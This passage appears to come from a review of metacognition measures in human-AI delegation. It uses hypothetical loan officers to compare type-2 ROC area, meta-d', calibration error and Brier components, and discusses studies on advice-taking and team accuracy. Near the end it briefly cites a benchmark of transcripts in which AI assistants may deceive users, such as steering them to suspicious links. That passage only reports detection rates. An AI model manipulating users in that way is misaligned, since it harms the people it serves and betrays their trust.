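Even a two-choice task can break the standard model's assumption that both curves have the same spread. Defaulters may be a more varied group than good payers, since people fail to repay for many reasons. An officer might then seem to monitor her "default" predictions better than her "repay" predictions. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, show that unequal spreads and unequal self-knowledge can produce the same pattern of ratings, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the ratings alone. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, recommends assuming equal spreads unless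 the researcher can measure them without using confidence, for example by changing how common each kind of item is.

### Which measure matters for delegation?

Suppose three officers each start with 1,000 files and hand the 300 they are least sure of to an AI that is equally accurate on every file. None of the officers leans toward either answer. The last two columns of the table compare each officer's choice with picking 300 files at random.

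| Officer | d' | Would get right | Meta-d' | M-ratio | Area | Own errors among the 300 least sure | Own errors among 300 random files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1.5 | 773 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 99 | 68 |
| Paul | 0.9 | 674 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 136 | 98 |
| Vera | 1.5 | 773 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 122 | 68 |

Each additional error among the 300 means one more right answer among the files the officer keeps. Choosing files by confidence instead of at random therefore gains Nadia 31 correct answers, Paul 38 and Vera 54. Paul and Vera both have a perfect M-ratio, yet Vera gains much more. Paul's ratio is far better than Nadia's, but he gains only slightly more than she does, because he has more errors to find. The gain depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in absolute terms and on how many errors there are, not on whether the officer could have done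 better with the information she had.

The M-ratio helps decide what to do about a low area. Nadia and Paul both have an area of 0.65. Nadia uses information in her predictions that she doesn't use when judging her confidence. If she learned to use it for both, she would match Vera, and her gain would rise from 31 to 54. Paul already judges his confidence using all the information he uses in his predictions, so practice at judging his own certainty would not help him. He would have to get better at lending.

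The area and the M-ratio can rank two models in opposite orders. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the positive-or-negative task had a larger area than Mistral-Medium-2508 on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean, who made this comparison, present it as a shortcoming of the area, and it is one if the question is which model makes better use of the information it has. But the area is the better guide to which set of answers can be sorted more reliably into right and wrong.

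Meta-d' can also indicate more information than the ratings provide. On the task with the deleted "the", Mistral had a meta-d' of 0.86. A perfect self-monitor with that meta-d' and a fine rating scale would have an area of about 0.64. Mistral's area was 0.55, and it used essentially only two of the five confidence levels. For someone using those ratings to decide which answers to trust, the 0.55 is the relevant figure.

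Fleming suggests that sensitivity may be enough to find out whether people have any self-knowledge on a task, but that efficiency is better for comparing groups or conditions that differ in skill. A study of whether training improves monitoring should therefore report the M-ratio if the task allows it, since training may also raise skill. For a study that tries to predict who will gain from delegating, the area under the type-2 ROC curve is more useful, with skill as a separate predictor. Dividing by d' would give Paul and Vera the same score, although Vera's confidence is a much better guide to which files to hand over.

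## How does this differ from being well calibrated?

The area under the type-2 curve and meta-d' use only the order of a person's ratings, so they can't show whether a 4 from Dana is too high or too low. If she instead writes "90%" on some files, her manager can test her calibration by checking whether she got about 90% of them right.

Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. An officer who is 80% sure on average and gets 70% right is overconfident by 10 points. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If another officer's stated confidence is 20 points too high on half her files and 20 points too low on the other half, her overconfidence is zero.

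Expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to catch such cases. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, calculate it by sorting a person's answers into bins by stated confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

The vertical bars drop the sign, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The second officer's ECE is 0.20 if the two halves of her files fall in separate bins. Chance errors also add up, so a perfectly calibrated person who answers 20 items, four in each of five bins between 50% and 100%, would have an average ECE of about 0.16. With tests that short, ECE is better for comparing groups than for judging one person.

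### What goes into the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To see where these come from, take all the answers to which a person gives confidence p, and let a be the share of them that are right. Their average score is

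a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error at that confidence level. Its average over all answers is called reliability, a misleading name because a high value means poor calibration. The second term, a(1 − a), is large when the answers at that level are a mix of right and wrong, and zero when they are all right or all wrong. Its average equals uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers times the overall share of wrong ones, so it depends only on the person's overall accuracy. Resolution is the variance of a across confidence levels, which measures how much accuracy differs between them.

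Resolution is therefore the part that resembles metacognitive sensitivity, but it isn't the same as the area under the type-2 curve. Suppose Dana reversed her confidence ratings, giving the lowest to the files she usually got right. Her accuracy would differ between levels as much as before, so her resolution would stay the same, but her area would fall from 0.74 to 0.26.

### Three officers with the same 70 right answers

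Suppose three more officers, A, B and C, read Dana's 100 files and make the same predictions as her, so each gets 70 right. A and B are also surest about the same files as Dana. At her four confidence levels, from 4 down to 1, the predictions are right 90%, 68%, 55% and 40% of the time. A states those figures as the chances of being right, B states 99%, 95%, 90% and 80%, and C states 70% for every file.

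| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70% | 93% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.176 | 0.246 | 0.210 |
| Area under the type-2 curve | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

A's 40% confidence looks odd in a task with two possible answers, since an officer who thinks an answer is only 40% likely to be right should switch to the other one. Ma and colleagues explained this to their participants and let them state only 50% to 100%. But A gave a confidence of 40% on only 15 files and got 6 right, which is well within what guessing would produce.

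C is perfectly calibrated, but C's confidence contains no information about which predictions are wrong. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of how AI affects people's self-assessment, describes calibration as the way to quantify metacognition. By that standard, C would get a perfect score. Using the Brier score instead doesn't fix this, because it ranks C above B even though B's confidence contains as much information about errors as A's.

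Each of them can now delegate files to an AI that is right on 77% of files, whichever files it receives. Each follows the sensible rule of delegating any file on which they are less than 77% sure.

A keeps the 40 files marked 90%, gets 36 of them right, and hands the other 60 to the AI, which should get about 46 right. Team accuracy is therefore about 82%, better than either A or the AI alone. B is never less than 80% sure, so B delegates nothing and stays at 70%. C is never more than 70% sure, so C delegates everything and gets the AI's 77%.

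Like Rosa, who called herself confident too readily, B only needs a different cut-off. If the manager tells B to delegate whenever B is less than 97% sure, B hands over the same 60 files as A and the team reaches 82%. The manager could also keep the original rule and read B's 99% as 90%, B's 95% as 68%, and so on. Neither remedy would help C, because C's confidence, like Ben's, is unrelated to errors.

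Both remedies require a record of B's past answers. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of whether people can learn calibration by watching an AI, notes that it often takes 100 or more judgements to estimate one person's miscalibration. The remedies also work only if B gives different files different percentages. If B became so overconfident that B gave every file 99%, B's ratings would be as useless as C's.

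Miscalibration also does not always do harm. An officer who stated 99%, 75%, 70% and 65% on these files would be overconfident by 12 points but would still delegate the same files as A. Every percentage she states is wrong, but none is on the wrong side of 77%. How much harm a misplaced threshold does with a better or worse AI depends on the formula for team accuracy, which is given with the payoffs.

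### Teaching people to be calibrated

Most studies linking self-confidence to AI use have measured calibration, often with expected calibration error (ECE). Ma and colleagues ran three experiments in which people read a short profile of someone and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. When an AI took part, participants gave their own prediction and confidence, saw the AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer, so they were taking advice rather than delegating.

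In the first experiment, 94 people judged 20 profiles each. Those with a higher ECE made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Ma and colleagues call the first kind of error under-reliance and the second over-reliance. But their formulas count every wrong final answer, including cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake independently. The correlations may therefore partly reflect skill, because someone who is bad at guessing incomes will make more errors of both kinds and, unless her confidence is unusually low, will also have a higher ECE.

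The second experiment involved no AI. Ma and colleagues compared a control group with three others. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence, one placed bets on their answers, and one first practised with feedback after each answer on whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. Explaining and feedback lowered ECE, but betting did not reliably lower it. All three interventions also made people more accurate. Participants were poor judges of their own calibration. The control group had the worst ECE, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups rated theirs.

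In the third experiment, 57 people received the feedback training before working with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 60 did not. The trained group had a lower ECE, made fewer under-reliance errors and reached higher final accuracy. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. That is a good policy only if both the person's and the AI's confidence percentages match how often each is right, so calibration has an advantage here over merely ranking answers by confidence. The policy also led the trained group to make more errors than the untrained group on profiles where the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right.

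It is less clear that better calibration produced the higher accuracy. The trained group already got 78% right before seeing the AI's answer, more than the untrained group, and did not improve by a statistically significant amount after seeing it. On the profiles where people initially disagreed with the AI, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The training also showed people the correct answers to extra profiles, so they practiced the task as well as judging their confidence.

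Ma and colleagues also classify single answers, calling an answer "matched" if the person was confident and right or unsure and wrong. These are the type-2 hits and type-2 correct rejections from the table of confidence and correctness, so this measure comes closer to sensitivity than ECE does. However, it changes with the general level of confidence. If "confident" means at least 75% sure, B is matched on 70 files because B is always confident and usually right. A is matched on only 62, even though A ranks the files the same way and gives far better percentages.

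Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, used the same income task and a similar form of feedback. They first asked 128 people to judge 20 profiles without AI, and called someone well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 points of their accuracy. Over 90% were overconfident and fewer than 1% underconfident. Twenty answers are too few to classify anyone with much certainty. Someone who says 75% and is right 75% of the time in the long run would still miss the 5-point margin on 20 profiles more than two times in five. But chance would make about as many people appear underconfident as overconfident, so the general overconfidence looks real.

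In Cau and Spano's second experiment, 159 people went through the feedback phase and then judged 20 more profiles. Those who judged these without AI were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than they had been during the feedback phase. This may not contradict Ma and colleagues' result, because they compared people who had received feedback with people who had not. Cau and Spano compared the same people during and after feedback, so they may have missed a benefit that appeared early in the feedback phase.

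ECE did improve for people who gave their own answer first and then saw the AI's. Cau and Spano attribute this to people moving both their answers and their confidence towards the AI's. If so, the lower ECE is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. An officer who copies the predictions and percentages of a well-calibrated AI becomes well calibrated, but she could still know as little as C about which files she would have got right alone.

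Cau and Spano also describe a 2024 study in which Han and Dunning compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were generally less overconfident, but their resolution, or sensitivity, was low, and when they chose a wrong answer, they were at least as confident in it as non-experts were. Resolution in that study concerned people's own correctness, as it does for A, B and C. An organisation that chose its experts for their low overconfidence might therefore get people who still couldn't tell which of their answers to hand over.

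### Overestimating a test score

Another way to measure overconfidence is to ask people after a test how many questions they got right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT, which they had to prompt at least once per problem. On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

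They also rated their confidence after each problem on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". These ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't show whether someone is calibrated, but they do give an area under the type-2 curve, which averaged 0.62. By contrast, someone's estimate of their own test score shows whether they overestimate their performance overall, but not which answers they doubt.

The two measures were almost unrelated. In the first experiment, people who overestimated their scores by more did not have smaller areas (a correlation of 0.03). Among the AI users in the second, they had only slightly smaller ones (−0.16). Each area was estimated from 20 answers, about a third of them wrong, so the estimates are noisy, which weakens any correlation. The result is therefore only weak evidence that overconfidence and sensitivity are separate.

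The second experiment gives reason to doubt that AI causes the overestimation, because it included 207 people who worked without AI and 245 who used it. Aalto University's press notice about this work, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, would lead readers to conclude that AI is the cause.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
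| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Area under the type-2 curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Both groups expected about four more correct answers than they had. ChatGPT raised scores and expectations by nearly the same amount. People without AI did no better than the AI users' area of 0.62, which Fernandes and colleagues read as a sign that AI users monitor themselves poorly. The researchers found more overestimation with AI in the first experiment, where they compared their participants with an earlier sample who had worked alone. The second experiment's own control group is the better comparison.

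A delegator has to know which problems she could solve on her own, and an area computed from assisted answers doesn't measure that. The AI users rated answers they had given after consulting ChatGPT, and in the first experiment 59% of them described relying on it heavily, so their confidence mixed knowledge of themselves with trust in the AI.

People can underestimate their scores and still have some idea of which answers they got wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in five groups, four of which had an AI, a feedback scheme or a reward scheme, alone or together. On a final test with six items, every group underestimated its score, by between half an item and one item on average. Confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in all five groups, with an average area of 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group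 with AI only. Neither the underestimation nor the area differed significantly between the groups. The areas could be calculated for only 401 people, because the calculation needs at least one right and one wrong answer, and the rest got all six items right or all six wrong.

### Learning how sure to be from an AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment in which people's probability estimates improved but little else did. 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's verdict after each, and finally judged a new set without feedback or AI.

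The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers showed its verdicts to three groups in different ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched the AI's accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the overly cautious display became better calibrated. Its reliability score, where lower is better, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' scores hardly changed. Novices tend to be far too certain, and the cautious AI showed them a level of doubt that suited their own ability. The study fits a curve that relates stated probabilities to actual frequencies. Its average slope implies that when people in this group said 90%, the cell was a blast about 65% of the time before they saw the AI and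 about 77% afterwards.

Their resolution rose by 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups. In this study, resolution describes how well the stated probabilities separate blasts from other cells, whereas in the table of officers it concerns the person's own correctness.

A participant can have above-average resolution for the diagnosis and none for her own correctness. Suppose half the cells are blasts, and she puts the chance of a blast at 90% for half of the images and 10% for the rest. Of the cells she marks 90%, 80% are blasts, and of those she marks 10%, 20% are. Her resolution for the diagnosis is 0.09, higher than the real participants' average of about 0.06. But she is always 90% sure of her answer, whether it is "blast" or "non-blast", and always has an 80% chance of being right. Her resolution for her own correctness is therefore zero and her area is 0.5, so she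 knows no more about her errors than C does.

A further analysis comes closer to measuring self-knowledge. People could have improved their calibration by toning down all their judgements equally, or by learning which cells deserve more doubt. To tell these apart, the researchers corrected each person's probabilities from before and after exposure to the AI for over-certainty. This correction removes the effect of toning down every judgement equally, so any remaining gain must come from distributing certainty better across cells. Very little gain remained, and no more in the groups that had seen probabilities than in the group that had seen only verdicts. The researchers had not planned this analysis and judged it by eye from a graph, but it agrees with their other results. The group with the cautious display seems to have moved partway from B's percentages towards A's without getting better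 at telling doubtful cells from clear ones.

The same data could also show whether the novices became better at spotting their own errors. A stated 10% chance of a blast is 90% confidence in the answer "non-blast". Converting the judgements this way gives each person a type-2 curve, and the test would be to compare the area under the curve before and after the exposure.

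## When does metaknowledge make delegation pay?

Suppose Dana can now hand any of her 100 files to an AI that is right on 77% of them. We also assume the AI is equally likely to be right on every file, whether or not Dana would have got it right herself. This second assumption is often false, and dropping it changes the result a good deal, but it makes the effect of Dana's metaknowledge easy to isolate.

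Let p be Dana's accuracy (0.70) and a the AI's (0.77). H is the share of her would-be right answers that she keeps, and F is the share of her would-be wrong answers that she keeps. These are the type-2 hit rate and false-alarm rate, with "I'll keep this one" in place of "I'm confident". She gets pH of all files right herself. The AI receives the rest and gets a share a of them right, so team accuracy is

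A = pH + a[1 − pH − (1 − p)F]

which rearranges to

A = a + p(1 − a)H − a(1 − p)F

The first term is what the team would score if she delegated everything. The second is her gain from keeping files that she gets right and the AI would have got wrong. The third is her loss from keeping files that she gets wrong and the AI would have got right.

If Dana keeps only the 40 files she rates 4, as officer A did, team accuracy is 82.2%. If she instead delegates 60 files at random, it is 74.2%, so choosing by confidence adds 8 points.

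With no metaknowledge, H equals F and the formula reduces to a + (p − a)H, which always lies between the person's accuracy and the AI's. So someone like Ben, working with the AI, can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone. With perfect metaknowledge, H is 1 and F is 0, and the team fails only when both would have failed, which would give an accuracy of 93.1%. Dana's ratings take her about a third of the way from the AI's 77% to that limit.

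### Where to draw the line

If Dana delegates only the 15 files she rates 1, which are guesses, team accuracy is 75.6%. That is better than her own 70% but worse than delegating every file. She is right on only 55% of the files she rates 2, and the AI would do better on those too.

Each time she lowers her threshold by a level, both H and F rise. An increase in H is worth p(1 − a), or 0.161 per unit, and an increase in F costs a(1 − p), or 0.231 per unit. Keeping another level therefore pays only while the type-2 ROC curve is steeper than

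a(1 − p) / [p(1 − a)] = 0.231 / 0.161 = 1.43

Dana's curve has a slope of 3.86 over level 4, then 0.91, 0.52 and 0.29 over levels 3, 2 and 1. She should stop after level 4, the last level where the slope is above 1.43. On a smooth curve, the best threshold is the point where the slope equals 1.43.

She should keep a file if she is more likely than the AI to be right on it. The slope over any level is her odds of being right at that level divided by her overall odds of being right, p/(1 − p). The slope she needs is the AI's odds of being right divided by the same number, so her overall accuracy cancels out. If delegating a file takes time or money worth k correct answers, she should keep it whenever her chance of being right is above a − k.

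The best threshold moves with the AI's accuracy, and so does the price of missing it. The table shows team accuracy in per cent.

| AI's accuracy | Delegate all | Keep level 4 | Keep levels 3–4 | Keep levels 2–4 | Keep all | Best gain over the better one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| 70 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 8.0 |
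| 77 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| 95 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 78.3 | 70.0 | 0 |

Metaknowledge is most useful when the AI is about as accurate as Dana. An AI that is right 95% of the time beats her even on the files she is surest of, so her ratings can't help her choose which files to delegate. An AI that is right less than 40% of the time does worse than she does even on her guesses, so she should keep every file. Her choice among the three middle thresholds hardly matters with the 60% AI, but if she is overconfident and delegates only her guesses to the 95% AI, she loses almost 17 points.

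The gain also shrinks faster than the AI's errors do. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) simulated a person whose confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100% and is perfectly calibrated. Given an AI with accuracy a, that person should keep the items on which their confidence exceeds a. These make up a share 1 − a of all items, and the person would get (1 + a)/2 of them right. The gain in accuracy over the AI alone is therefore (1 − a)²/2, which is 2 percentage points if the AI is 80% accurate and half a point if it is 90% accurate. Halving the AI's errors cuts the gain to a quarter.

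The area under the curve also doesn't determine who will gain from delegating, because officers with the same area can have curves of different shapes. Suppose Lena and Tom each get 70 of 100 files right. Lena is certain of 35 of her right answers and equally unsure about all her other answers. Tom knows that 15 of his 30 wrong answers are wrong and is equally sure of all his other answers. Both have an area of 0.75. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, Lena should keep her 35 certain files and delegate the rest, which brings the team to 96.8%. Tom should delegate everything, because he would be right on only 82% of the files he kept. With an AI that is right 50% of the time, Tom should delegate only his 15 known errors, which brings the team to 77.5%, while Lena should keep everything and stay at 70%.

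### Keeping a file and answering a question

Exam candidates face nearly the same choice as Dana when a test deducts points for errors and gives nothing for a blank. The two can be matched exactly. Her gain over the AI, divided by 1 − a, is

pH − [a/(1 − a)] × (1 − p)F

which is the average score on a test that gives one point for a right answer and deducts a/(1 − a) points for a wrong one. Delegating to the 77% AI is equivalent to leaving a question blank on a test that deducts 3.35 points per error. A 50% AI corresponds to a deduction of one point.

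Psychologists have studied this choice in experiments on memory. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person finds the best answer they can, judges how likely it is to be right, and volunteers it if that probability reaches a criterion. They may choose badly because they misjudge the probability (poor monitoring), because they don't act on their own judgements (low control sensitivity), or because their criterion is too high or too low for the payoffs.

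To measure the three separately, they gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, students had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could leave blanks. Some students gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, based on a random sample of 15 questions. Others gained one shekel for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong answer, based on every answer they gave.

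Students' confidence tracked correctness well, with an average gamma of 0.87 when they had to produce the answer and 0.68 when they chose from five options. It predicted which answers they volunteered even better, with gammas of 0.97 and 0.93, so they relied on their confidence somewhat more than its accuracy justified. Gamma is inflated because it ignores ties, but a single confidence threshold for each student also accounted for 92% of their decisions about which answers to volunteer.

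The students' thresholds moved with the payoffs, but not far enough. With the small penalty, the average threshold was 61%, compared with an ideal of 50% for a well-calibrated person. With the large penalty, it was 84%, compared with an ideal of 91%. The students knew they would never have to pay a net loss, which may have made the large penalty less frightening. If people treat an AI as these students treated a blank, they will delegate too much to a poor AI and too little to an excellent one. This is a guess, because a blank has a fixed, known value, whereas people may be unsure how good an AI is or dislike using one.

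A second experiment, with 30 students, included questions that people often get wrong with confidence, such as naming the capital of Australia (many say Sydney). On these questions, students were 32% confident on average but 12% correct, and the gamma between confidence and correctness was 0.26, against 0.90 on ordinary questions. They still relied on confidence to decide which answers to volunteer (the gamma between confidence and volunteering was 0.88, against 0.95), and their confidence threshold for answering was about the same. Koriat and Goldsmith argue that people have no better guide than their own confidence, so they follow it even when it hardly predicts whether they are right.

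### One point against a curve

In *No Special K!*, Higham (2007) treated the decision to answer or leave a blank as a type-2 judgement. Participants answered questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and lost either 0.25 or 4 points for each error. By the conversion above, a blank was worth as much as delegating to an AI with an accuracy of 20% or 80%, respectively. Higham also collected participants' best guesses for the questions they had left blank. He needed these to count the correct answers they had withheld, and so to calculate H and F.

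Dana's keep-or-delegate choices give one value of H and one of F, which a researcher can also plot as a single point on the same graph as the curve from her confidence ratings. Her team accuracy could end up at about 75%, below the AI's 77%, in two ways.

- She keeps every file she rates 2 or higher. Her point is at F = 0.70 and H = 0.91, exactly on her curve but too far along it. Team accuracy is 75.6%.
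- She keeps 40 files, the ideal number, but only 20 of them are files she rated 4. The other 20 are loans to farmers, which she enjoys working on. She gets 29 of the 40 right. Her point is at F = 0.37 and H = 0.41, far below her curve, which has a height of 0.73 there. Team accuracy is 75.2%.

A new threshold would fix the first problem but not the second, where Dana's confidence is useful but she doesn't act on it. If her monitoring were as poor as Ben's, neither a new threshold nor following her confidence more closely would help. Her point could also lie clearly above the curve. That would suggest that her choices use information her ratings don't capture, perhaps because the rating scale is coarse or because she looked at the file again before deciding.

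Type-2 analysis doesn't make this comparison by itself. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, points out that signal detection theory assumes people decide by placing a criterion on their evidence, and that researchers applying it to memory reports had therefore ignored control sensitivity, the degree to which people act on their confidence. The omission does little harm among university students, because they nearly always act on their confidence. Studies have sometimes found lower control sensitivity in old age, in mental illness and under psychoactive drugs.

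In Higham's second experiment, participants also rated their confidence, which gave a full type-2 curve. Deducting 0.25 points for a wrong answer on a five-option question exactly cancels the expected gain from a blind guess. The rationale for this penalty is that candidates either know an answer or guess blindly, much as Lena is certain about 35 files and at a loss on the rest. According to Higham, the curves did not fit this account and were better described by two overlapping normal distributions of confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. This is encouraging for delegation because someone with graded confidence can raise or lower their threshold as the AI gets better or worse, whereas Lena has only one useful place to put hers.

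Some participants in that experiment also received feedback on their answers, and afterwards they seemed to volunteer answers at lower levels of stated confidence. Higham interpreted this to mean that feedback had changed only how they put numbers on their feelings. Goldsmith finds it more plausible that they had really become less confident, and had lowered their threshold to keep answering a reasonable number of questions. The data fit both accounts, and team accuracy is the same under either, since it depends only on H and F. But an employer who tells staff to delegate whenever they are less than 77% sure needs to know that the numbers mean the same thing before and after training.

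### A less accurate but more sensitive partner

The more accurate officer is not always the better one to pair with an AI, because team accuracy depends on H and F as well as on p. If an officer gets 76 files right but can't tell which ones, she does best to delegate everything to the AI, which is 77% accurate, and the team scores 77%. Dana gets only 70 right, but her team reaches 82.2%.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out the mirror image of this case, in which the AI's confidence is informative. A person sees the AI's answer and its confidence and goes with the AI only when it is confident enough. If c is the person's accuracy, the same on every item, θ is the AI's accuracy, and d is the distance between the AI's confidence when right and when wrong (in standard deviations, on a log-odds scale), then the best achievable accuracy is

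c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], with r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). This is the team-accuracy formula with the roles exchanged. 1 − Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and 1 − Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The formula allows what Li and Steyvers call an inversion scenario, where a less accurate AI with more informative confidence gives the better result. Inversions disappear when the person is almost always wrong, because they should then follow the AI every time and its confidence makes no difference.

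They tested this with 110 people, who watched 100 short animations of falling dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. Alone, they were right 55% of the time. The table compares their final accuracy under each of five AIs with the formula's value for a person who is right 55% of the time.

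| AI's accuracy | Area for the AI's confidence | Best possible by the formula | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People did significantly better with the 55% AI than with any of the first three, even though it was right less often. They came close to the formula's values without anyone teaching them a rule, though they saw the correct answer after every animation. The two groups that slightly beat the formula had started from 57%.

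This was advice rather than delegation. Someone who delegates without seeing the AI's confidence can't benefit from how informative that confidence is, and has to rely on their own. The abstract of *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a companion study, reports that higher sensitivity in either the human or the AI can improve joint decisions, based on a data set of real images.

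In the experiment, unlike in much real work, the person and the AI also had little reason to fail on the same animations, because every animation had the same numbers of dots and the researchers set the AI's accuracy themselves.

### When the AI finds the same files hard

Loan files differ in difficulty, and Dana and the AI may both get a thin or misleading file wrong. The next table compares three AIs that are each right on 77 of her 100 files. The first is equally accurate on all of them, the second is least accurate on the files where Dana is least accurate, and the third is most accurate on those files.

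| Dana's confidence | Files | Dana right | Even AI | Similar AI | Opposite AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 90% | 77% | 92% | 65% |
| 3 | 25 | 68% | 77% | 77% | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 55% | 77% | 65% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 15 | 40% | 77% | 53% | 90% |
| Team accuracy if Dana keeps level 4 | | | 82.2% | 76.2% | 87.0% |

The similar AI is more accurate than she is at every level of her confidence, so she should delegate everything. Team accuracy is 76.2% if she keeps level 4, about 74% if she keeps levels 3 and 4, and about 72% if she delegates only her guesses. She knows as much about her own errors as before. Her area (0.742), meta-d' and calibration are identical in all three columns, so none of them can be used to tell which kind of AI she is working with.

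A general identity covers all three cases. On a delegated item, the team's answer is the AI's, so the result is the same as if the AI had worked alone. On a kept item, the result differs from the AI's only if exactly one of them is right. Therefore

A − a = P(kept, only the person right) − P(kept, only the AI right)

This needs no assumption about the AI or how the person chose. If the AI is equally accurate on every item, the two probabilities are p(1 − a)H and a(1 − p)F, which gives the earlier formula. With the similar AI, Dana gets 36 of her level 4 files right and the AI would have got 36.8 right, so she loses 0.8 points by keeping them.

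The identity also implies that a point below the curve can reflect good knowledge of the AI. Dana would get 11 of her 20 farm loans right. If the AI had seen few farm loans in training and would get only 8 right, she would gain three correct answers by keeping the loans herself, even though she doubts many of her answers. A researcher who compared her choices only with her own confidence would mistake her knowledge of the AI for a failure of control.

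### How far the errors overlap

A person can improve on the AI's accuracy by at most the share of items that only the person gets right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, estimated that share on eight collections of difficult items, from searchable facts and graduate-level science to transcripts of AI assistants that may be deceiving someone. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the majority answer of several people recruited online. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer 49.9%.

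Handing over the items that one side finds hard helps much less when the other side finds them hard too. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, compared with about 16% if their errors had been unrelated. Part of this gap arises because some collections were hard for both sides. On one set of expert-level questions, the people got 12.5% right and the model 19.3%. But assuming unrelated errors within each collection still gives about 12%, so the two sides also tended to fail on the same items within a collection. On the 122 test items chosen because the model was least sure of them, its accuracy fell to 37.7% and the people's fell to 35.2%.

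Perfect choices between the human and AI answers could have added about 9 points to the model's score. Xu and colleagues had a program choose using both sides' confidence, adjusted to match past accuracy. The best version added 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero. The participants were not experts, and specialists would presumably be right on more of the items the model gets wrong. But a stronger model leaves less to correct. The researchers dropped a ninth collection because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of it, which would have left people at most 1.7 points to add.

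The errors overlapped less in two of the three collections about deception. In one of them, where an assistant might be steering a user towards a threat such as a suspicious link, the people did slightly better than the model (83.3% against 81.7%). The people tended to notice social manipulation, while the model noticed technical threats. But across all three collections, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. To benefit from the difference, someone would have to know which kinds of deception people catch and the model misses.

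## What must a study record to measure this reliably?

The calculations about Dana used her own answers on all 100 files, including the ones she would hand over. A company normally doesn't have her answers on those files, because it gets only the AI's predictions for them. A researcher who wants to measure her metaknowledge has to collect her answer on every file, even the ones she delegates.

### The files she gives away

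Suppose Dana delegates the 35 files she rates 1 or 2 to the AI that is right on 77% of files. The table shows what a researcher would conclude about her under each of four ways of treating those files.

| Treatment of the 35 delegated files | Dana's apparent accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Dana answers them too | 70% | 0.74 |
| The researcher leaves them out | 82% | 0.67 |
| The researcher scores the AI's answers as hers | 80% | 0.60 |
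| The researcher counts them all as errors | 53% | 0.92 |

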